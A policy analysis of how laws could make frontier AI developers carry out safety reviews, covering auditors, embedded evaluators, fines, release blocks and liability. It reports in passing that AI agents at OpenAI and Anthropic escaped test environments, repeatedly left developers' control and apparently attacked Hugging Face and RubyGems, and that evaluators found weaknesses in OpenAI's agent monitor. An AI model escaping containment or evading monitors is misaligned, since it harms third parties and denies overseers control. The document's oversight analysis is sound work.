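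Legislators can reduce part of this to checking whether required steps were done by setting minimums, such as a number of testing days, access to a version without safeguards, or a repeat of some tests by outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company, and a rule could specify the level it requires. But developers will aim for whatever minimum the rule sets, and a fixed list of tests soon goes out of date, so someone still has to judge whether the tests were the right ones.

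### Who can check

| Checker | What it can see | Who pays | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself (self-report) | Everything | The developer | Whatever it prefers not to look for or disclose |
| Hired auditor | Files, systems and staff that the contract or the law opens to it | The developer | Problems outside the agreed scope, or ones it is reluctant to report to a client |
| Licensed verification body | Much the same as an auditor, but to standards the state approves | Usually the developer, unless the law sets up a common fund | Dangers that the standards don't cover |
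| Government institute | Models that developers submit, with help from security experts | Taxpayers | Models it never receives, and changes after testing |
| Embedded evaluator | Training, internal use and conversations with staff | The developer, or the evaluator's own funders | Whatever the access agreement excludes |
| Whistleblower | Shortcuts and motives that no file records | Nobody, and the employee risks a career | Faults that no employee has noticed |

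Self-reports are the cheapest and weakest check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, California could enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right for cursory reviews, which look complete from outside. Self-reports still help because they put the company's account on record. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that files a false report to hide a skipped review commits another violation.

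Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, but the British and American ones have worked with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. A rule could give the institutes a right to test, although they would need enough staff to examine every covered model before its deadline.

Whistleblowers are the most likely to expose a review that the company deliberately cut short. In 2025, for example, the public learned about OpenAI's shortened testing from insiders. Illinois bans retaliation against employees who report violations or serious public safety risks, and requires large developers to set up anonymous internal channels. But an internal report may reach the managers who skipped the review, so employees also need a protected route to the regulator.

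Insiders may have become more cautious after OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, Boise State Public Radio reported. The stated reason was improper sharing of information in an outside collaboration, according to thezvi. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, colleagues now have reason to worry about what they are allowed to tell an evaluator.

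Accident reports can also reveal a skipped review. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A regulator that receives a report can ask for the review file for the model involved. Insurers may also inspect developers for their own reasons.

### What Illinois and California have enacted

Illinois is the first of the three states to require outside audits. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety every year. The auditor examines whether the company substantially complies with the Act and whether its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version and send them to the state. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a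 move from developers' own documents to independent verification.

An annual audit comes too late to stop a release that skipped review. If Alder skips a review in February and the auditor arrives in December, Alder has already had ten months of sales. The audit can still deter Alder if a large enough penalty follows. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but those for frontier AI are still only proposals, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as compliance.

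California has begun by developing a supply of AI auditors. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier proposals in the state included third-party audits, but SB 53 left them out. In 2026 the governor signed two further bills. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

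Both descriptions come from *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), and neither mentions a requirement that developers be audited. An expert quoted by CIO Dive called the state's auditing framework a first step towards more required or expected audits. On 18 November the governor published recommendations, not yet law, that would go much further by requiring independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment.

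The Carnegie report, *Trust but Verify*, concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The report's list of contributors suggests how small the field is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer works at Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI. A state that suddenly required audits of every developer would have to choose auditors from a small group, many of whom have worked with the companies concerned or may want to.

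### How far the embedded evaluators have got

Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. By December, Anthropic had gone further. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

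METR may also describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. But no other evaluator has this status. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish their results.

OpenAI's four pilots are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and some of the company's alignment tests. Transluce writes that this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full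 findings. In return, Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo is already in a dispute with OpenAI over its pilot. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI now interpreted the entire scope as part of a single model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the plan. Chen said that evaluators had the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell who is right. Nightingale, a safety research group, expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

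A review rule must set out in advance what happens when an evaluator reports that it could not reach a conclusion. If that counts as a completed review, a developer can protect itself by withholding evidence. The rule should treat the review as incomplete whenever the developer prevented a conclusion by refusing reasonable access.

None of OpenAI's four pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out, and this is a larger gap for enforcement. The pilots study whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, which is useful, but an evaluator could answer both questions well without learning that OpenAI had released another model without a review.

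Access inside a company can still produce findings that outsiders would miss. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that a conventional auditor may lack. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this freedom as essential. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. All of these arrangements are voluntary, so either company could end them.

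### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

The developer chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, so an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. A strict firm may lose business to a lenient one even if nobody asks either to lie. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer still hires the auditor.

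There is good evidence from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues gave some factories randomly chosen auditors who were paid from a central pool and faced spot checks. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories polluted less. The result probably applies better to missing reviews than to thin ones, because experts may honestly disagree about whether a safety review was thorough enough, whereas a second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again.

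For AI, most of the proposed remedies concern money. Anthropic's criteria state that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A group of evaluators went further in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, would not meet that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

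Some evaluators refuse payment but still depend on the companies they evaluate for access. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, and METR doesn't accept compensation for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models, as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text.

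Depending on a developer for access doesn't always make an evaluator lenient. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May, and five months later Anthropic gave it the deepest access any evaluator has. But this is one company, at a time when it wanted to show that it welcomed scrutiny, and a rule shouldn't rely on that continuing. It would be safer for the regulator to assign evaluators, pay them from a levy on all covered developers and give them a legal right to access and to publish. Cooling-off periods before an evaluator can join a developer would also help, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes them among its protocols. However, they make the work less attractive to the few people who can do it.

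### When the regulator is wrong

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a developer that reviews is safe from punishment. Suppose instead that the regulator wrongly finds a compliant developer in breach with probability e. If Birch reviews, Alder now expects 10 − (e × penalty) from reviewing and 14 − (p × penalty) from skipping. Reviewing is at least as profitable when

(p − e) × penalty ≥ 4.

The condition is the same if Birch skips. With p = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the penalty must be at least 10 instead of 8. The table keeps p at 0.5 and varies e.

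| False-finding probability (e) | Smallest penalty that deters | Expected loss for a developer that reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 16 |

With e = 0.25, both developers review and expect to keep 6 each, which is less than the 8 they would have earned with no rule. In this example, the rule leaves them worse off whenever e is more than a third of p. The public may still be better off, but both developers would have good reason to lobby against the rule. If e equals p, no penalty can deter skipping, because a developer is as likely to pay it after reviewing as after skipping.

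Raising the penalty increases the harm to compliant developers. With e = 0.1, doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 also doubles their expected loss, from 1 to 2, and they can't avoid it by following the rule. They can only make a finding against them less likely, perhaps by choosing a lenient auditor or keeping fewer records of bad test results, which a regulator needs. Illinois offers some protection through a limited safe harbour for developers' good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances.

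A regulator is much more likely to make false findings when it judges whether a review was adequate than when it checks whether one was done. Suppose it proves 90% of skipped reviews and wrongly reports 1% of completed reviews as skipped. A penalty of about 4.5 is then enough. Now suppose it catches 30% of thin reviews and wrongly condemns 20% of adequate ones. If a thin review gains a developer as much as no review, the penalty has to be 40. Anthropic's report on automated research shows how a false finding could happen. If the law had treated METR's criticism as proof of a breach, Anthropic would have owed a penalty for a risk assessment that it had carried out and opened to outside review.

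The rule should therefore treat a skipped review differently from an inadequate one. A firm penalty suits a missing file or the wrong model version. If a review seems inadequate, the regulator should order the developer to repeat or extend the tests, because a mistaken order costs an honest developer much less than a large fine.

A second opinion also protects compliant developers, but it has a drawback. Suppose two checkers each have p = 0.5 and e = 0.1, and their errors are independent.

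| Rule for finding a breach | p | e | Smallest penalty | Expected loss for a developer that reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker decides | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Either of two is enough | 0.75 | 0.19 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Both must agree | 0.25 | 0.01 | 16.7 | 0.2 |

Requiring both checkers to agree almost eliminates the loss for compliant developers, but the penalty needed to deter skipping is then more than the 14 that a developer earns by being the only one to skip the review. Letting either checker trigger the penalty alone allows a smaller penalty but punishes more innocent developers. A second checker also helps less if the two make the same mistakes, which is likely when they come from the same small profession and use the same tests.

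## Setting fines and powers to block a release

Alder gains $4 billion by skipping its review, so even a regulator that catches every skipped review must take away at least that much to deter it. California and New York can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation. European fines are much larger but may still be too small. Regulators can also keep a model off the market, which removes the developer's head start and can deter it when no realistic fine would.

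### Forms of penalty

Penalties differ in what the regulator has to prove and in how soon the developer feels them.

| Penalty | What the regulator must prove | When the developer feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | A breach of the rule | After release, when the case ends |
| Share of turnover | A breach, and the turnover of the whole corporate group | After release, when the case ends |
| Surrender of profit | A breach, and how much profit came from it | After release, when the case ends |
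| Daily fine | A breach, and how many days it lasted | After release, but the sum grows until the developer complies |
| Personal liability of officers | That a particular person knew of the breach or was careless | After release, though the officer may worry about it beforehand |
| Suspension | A missing review or a danger, depending on the law | As soon as the order takes effect |
| Approval before release | Nothing at first, because the developer has to make the case for release | Before release |

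A fixed fine is the simplest to apply, but legislators have to choose the sum years before they know what a developer could gain by skipping review. A fine based on turnover grows with the company. If Alder's annual turnover is $70 billion, a 3% fine is $2.1 billion. That is about half of what Alder gains by skipping review, so it would skip even if it were certain to be caught. To deter Alder, the rate would have to be 5.7% if detection were certain and 11.4% if the chance of detection were 50%.

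Turnover is also a poor guide to what a company gains by skipping review. If Birch belonged to a conglomerate with a turnover of $400 billion, the same 3% fine would be $12 billion, enough to deter it at p = 0.33. A specialist AI company selling a nearly identical model would face a much smaller fine, even though it may depend more on releasing first.

A court can tie the penalty more closely to the gain by making the developer surrender its profit. But if the court takes only the 4 that Alder gained by skipping, Alder is no worse off when caught than if it had reviewed, and it keeps the 4 when it isn't caught, so skipping is still profitable at any p below 1. Taking Alder's whole profit of 14 deters skipping once p reaches 0.29, if Birch reviews. If Birch skips too, Alder has only 8 to lose, so p must be at least 0.5.

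California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agents involved escaped during testing, so it will be hard to show which profits came from the carelessness he alleges. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

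Daily fines suit late paperwork, because the developer can stop them at little cost by filing. They are much weaker against a skipped review. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill introduced in September by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, a single violation would take 16,000 days, or almost 44 years, to cost Alder $4 billion. The fine should also run from the day of release, because otherwise Alder could sell without penalty until the regulator notices.

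Personal liability doesn't have to match the company's gain to deter executives. An executive who might go to prison has a reason to refuse to sign a false statement, even if skipping the review would earn the company billions. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and those who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison. A signed decision to release a model could work the same way.

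However, prosecutors must prove what the person knew, which gives executives a reason to avoid finding out. Personal liability can also fall on the wrong people, such as an engineer who carries out a release but had no part in deciding to skip the review. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

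### What the current laws require

None of the three American state laws requires a model to pass a safety review, and the European Union comes only partway.

| Law | Main duties | Who must comply | Kind of duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish summaries of risk assessments at release | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish | January 2026 |
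| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Similar, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Same thresholds | Publish | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, plus a yearly outside audit | Similar thresholds | Publish, with a later check | January 2027; audits January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Companies placing such models on the EU market; the law presumes a model is covered above 10^25 operations | Review | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

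SB 53 covers a skipped review only indirectly. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside testers and reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Breaking the framework is a violation, so California could fine a developer that promised a thorough review and then skipped it. But the company writes its own framework, so it can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

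New York has copied much of this. Developers must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Large developers must also send the regulator summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). They must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). As in Illinois, the regulator gets a list of covered companies, but the statement covers each company's ownership and contact details, not what tests it ran.

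The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks they find. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Under the code's safety chapter, a company sets criteria for acceptable risk, gives the regulator a report on each model, and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This is close to requiring each model to pass a safety test, except that the developer sets the standard and decides whether the model meets it.

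The largest possible fines compare with Alder's gain as follows, for a single violation and a turnover of $70 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | Share of the $4 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | 0.025% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general | 0.025% to 0.075% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 52.5% |

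California would have to prove 4,000 separate violations to take away what Alder gained. New York's legislators originally set the maximum fine at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The cut made little difference to deterrence, because even $30 million is less than 1% of Alder's gain. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* puts the separate fine for not filing a disclosure statement at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

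Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules, giving the Commission misleading information and refusing it access to a model. The last two are useful when a breach of the rules is hard to prove, because a developer can't escape a fine just by withholding the evidence.

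Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate, and the Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

### What a block takes away

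Suppose the regulator blocks the release when it discovers that Alder skipped the review, instead of fining the company. Alder then has to finish the review while Birch sells, so Alder earns 4, the payoff of a developer whose rival reached the market first. If Birch reviews, Alder expects 14 − 10p from skipping and 10 from reviewing. Reviewing is at least as profitable as skipping when p is 0.4 or higher.

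Blocking the release costs Alder as much as a $10 billion fine would, but the regulator doesn't have to collect any money, so a block also works on a developer that couldn't pay such a fine.

A block is less reliable if Alder expects Birch to skip its review. Suppose the regulator can block either company and catches each independently with probability p. If it blocks only one, the other earns 14. If it blocks both, they finish their reviews and earn 10 each.

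| What Alder expects of Birch | Alder's payoff from skipping | Alder's payoff from reviewing | Lowest p at which reviewing is as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch reviews | 14 − 10p | 10 | 0.4 |
| Birch skips, and the regulator can block it | 8 + 2p | 4 + 10p | 0.5 |
| Birch skips, and the regulator cannot block it | 8 − 4p | 4 | 1 |

Between p = 0.4 and p = 0.5, each developer does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Both might review, but if each expects the other to skip, both will skip. From p = 0.5 upwards, Alder does better by reviewing, whatever it expects Birch to do. If Birch is beyond the regulator's reach, a block hardly threatens Alder, because Alder has already lost its head start and ends up with 4 whether it reviews or is blocked. An expected fine of 4 would still deter Alder from skipping the review.

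The order also has to come early. If Alder wins many of its customers before the block and still earns 9, p must be 0.8 against a reviewing Birch. If Alder still earns 10 or more, the block can't make reviewing the more profitable choice. No order can recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

In this example, wrongful blocks weaken deterrence less than wrongful fines do. A developer that did the review loses $6 billion if the regulator blocks its release by mistake. To deter skipping, p, the chance of catching a developer that skips review, must therefore be at least 0.4 + 0.6e, where e is the chance of a false finding. With e = 0.1, p has to rise only from 0.4 to 0.46, and a developer that did the review has an expected loss of $0.6 billion. With fines, at p = 0.5 and the same e, deterring skipping takes a $10 billion fine, which raises that expected loss to $1 billion.

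### Proposed powers to stop a model

Legislators in Washington and Sacramento are considering powers to block a release. Most of the proposals would let the government act only on evidence that a model is dangerous, but a regulator lacks that evidence when a developer has skipped the review.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A separate Senate draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge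 the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the draft's terms from Reuters, whose sources were two Senate aides, a person familiar with the talks and a lobbyist involved in them.

Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the much narrower power this bill would create. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

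Under a California proposal, officials could order a halt to a model on "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself.

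| Proposal | What the government would have to show | Who could stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| California recommendations | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing human control | State officials, with court review afterwards |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce |
| Senate draft | That the model is unsafe, by a test still under negotiation | The government, subject to a court challenge |
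| Anthropic's draft | Near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties, from listed causes | A federal judge, at the request of the Department of Commerce |

These powers might stop a model that has already started to cause trouble, but they would do little about Alder in February, when it has released a model without testing it and nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. A shared review rule also needs a simpler power that lets the regulator suspend a release because the review file is missing and requires it to lift the suspension when the file arrives. A regulator can prove in an afternoon that a file is missing, and an honest developer can quickly correct a mistake by producing the file.

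California's other recommendations would help with the weakness in SB 53. The state would set baseline standards, as the Governor of California announced, instead of enforcing whatever each company promises, so a developer couldn't protect itself with a vague framework. Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

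None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom planned an executive order to help state agencies prepare for bills that lawmakers had drafted from his recommendations. His successor, Xavier Becerra, says he wants "real shutdown authority" in law. The new legislature was due to meet briefly on 7 December and then recess until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office. A legislative expert interviewed in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) thought action before then was unlikely.

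In Congress, Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, so the two Republicans who were leading the Senate talks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar will lose control of the agenda in January. No text of the Senate draft was public in mid-September. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins have to start again. Democrats will hold 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a presidential veto on their own.

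### Whether a federal law should override the states

A block deters less when it covers less of the market. Suppose a regulator can block Alder from selling to a share s of its customers, but Alder can still sell to the rest. A block then makes Alder lose 10 × s instead of 10, and if Birch reviews, the detection probability p must be at least 0.4/s to deter Alder. If s is below 0.4, even certain detection isn't enough. No single American state is likely to account for 40% of a global developer's sales, which is a good reason to want a national rule.

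The technology industry also wants a national rule, but mainly to avoid conflicting state laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that such conflicts are costly, especially for small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. Most of the estimated saving is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the figure is weak evidence about what safety reviews would cost a few large developers.

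Preemption means that a federal law overrides state law. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version introduced on 23 July would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November changed this to a floor. The Senate draft would also override state laws, and Anthropic's draft would do so in some areas.

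Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year override of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection is strongest if the federal penalties are weak. A national law that capped fines at $1 million and barred states from setting stricter rules would cover every developer but deter none of them. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid this. Developers would have to duplicate some paperwork, but Congress could reduce that by letting them use one review file for every state.

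### The case against approval before release

Requiring approval seems to solve the detection problem. Anyone can see that a model is on sale and check whether its developer has a licence for it, so the probability of detecting a violation, p, is close to 1 for public releases. The main objections are that approval causes delay, that officials don't know enough to give it, and that companies will come to control the officials who do.

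The delay also holds back good models, including ones that would help people defend their computers. Supporters can reply that delaying every developer gives none of them a head start. If waiting for approval reduces Alder's and Birch's earnings by 1 each, both earn 9, which is still more than the 8 each would earn if both skipped the review. If waiting reduced their earnings by more than 2 each, they would be better off with no rule, although the public might not be.

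A deadline for the regulator limits how long a review can delay a release. The US Food and Drug Administration collects fees from companies and aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months. AI developers often replace their models sooner than that, so the deadline for reviewing a model would have to be weeks. The law must also specify what happens when the regulator misses the deadline. If the model is then approved automatically, an overworked regulator will let untested models through. If the developer has to keep waiting, a government can delay a company by not hiring enough staff to do the reviews.

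The most serious objection to letting a regulator block a release is its lack of expertise, because it would have to recruit from the same small field as the auditors. A regulator that relies on a company's own staff instead can miss dangers. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and a flight-control system that officials had not properly understood contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. This is evidence against regulators approving what they do not understand, but flying would hardly be safer if aircraft needed no approval.

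Regulatory capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the companies it oversees. Those companies have information the regulator needs and may later hire its staff. Large developers might also welcome an approval process that newcomers can't afford. Auditors face similar pressure. California's expert panel recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

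A government might also withhold approval to punish a company it dislikes. Court review gives some protection, but someone loses out while the court decides. Under California's proposal, the model stays off during the challenge, while under Anthropic's draft it stays on until a judge stops it. If a developer can keep selling through a long case, it may earn enough that the eventual order does it no harm.

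Most of these objections are to officials judging whether a model is safe, and they have much less force if officials only check that a review took place. A regulator could approve a release within a few days if its file is complete, and fully judge the safety only of models whose test results cross a stated danger level. This needs far fewer experts, and it suits a rule that requires models to be reviewed but not to pass. It wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a model after a thin review that looks complete on paper.

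### Where fines and blocks fail

Slow cases reduce the value of a fine. European enforcement of the AI Act began quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first requests went out on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. By early September, more than 30 companies had received them. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, after agents from both companies had broken out of their test environments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both in December or January. So far, the Commission has confirmed only the requests for information, and it has fined nobody under these powers.

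A contested case can last much longer. The Commission opened an investigation of Google's search practices in 2010, fined it €2.42 billion over its shopping service in 2017, and won the last appeal in 2024. For a company that earns 15% a year on its money, an $8 billion fine payable in seven years costs about $3 billion today. With that delay, deterring Alder at p = 0.5 would take a fine of about $21 billion, more than the $14 billion it earns when it alone skips review. Charging interest from the day of release would help, but only if the rate were close to what the company can earn.

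Developers may also try to avoid the rules by moving. The American state laws make this difficult because they apply based on where a model is used as well as where its developer is located. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. A company that moves its headquarters abroad must still comply unless it gives up its New York customers. But it can release the model elsewhere first and build its lead there. A regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in its country, though it can still block sales.

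Internal use is the largest gap. SB 53's release duties begin when a developer makes a model available to a third party. For internal use, the developer sends the state a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A developer could use a dangerous model internally for months before the state learned of it, and SB 53 would give the state no power to stop that use.

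European law has a similar limit. A European Commission official said the Commission would not apply the AI Act during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies even then, so the planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may have to settle the question.

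Extending the law to internal use wouldn't be enough, because regulators would still depend on the developer to tell them about that use. California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Henna Virkkunen, the European technology commissioner, said that companies do report incidents but that the Commission lacks an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are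 doing.

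## Using liability for harm

A victim can sue a developer without waiting for a regulator. Damages rise with the harm, so they can be thousands of times larger than California's maximum fine of $1 million. But Alder will expect to pay much less than the cost of the harm it risks, because victims can't collect more than the company has and often fail to prove their case.

### How a damages claim reaches a developer

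Suppose criminals use Alder's unreviewed model to break into a hospital's network, and a patient suffers a serious injury while the systems are down. If the patient sues Alder for negligence, the court will ask about duty, breach, causation and loss.

The patient must first show that Alder owed them a duty of care. Courts hesitate to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime unless the company could have foreseen it. A test result showing that the model can attack networks would make foreseeability easier to prove, but a developer that skipped the review has no such result. The patient must then show that Alder breached its duty by being less careful than a reasonable developer would have been.

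Causation is usually harder to prove, because the patient has to show that the criminals used Alder's model, that a review would have found the danger, and that Alder would then have fixed the model or held it back. Even showing whose model was used can be difficult. In May 2026 someone used hundreds of packages to attack RubyGems, a software package registry. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating. An injured patient would rarely have such specialists to help.

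Finally, the law must compensate the type of loss involved. It covers injuries and property damage, but in most American states, a business that only loses money because someone else's systems went down usually can't claim for negligence. Much of the cost of a large cyberattack is of this kind, so damages may fall well short of the harm even if the developer could pay for all of it.

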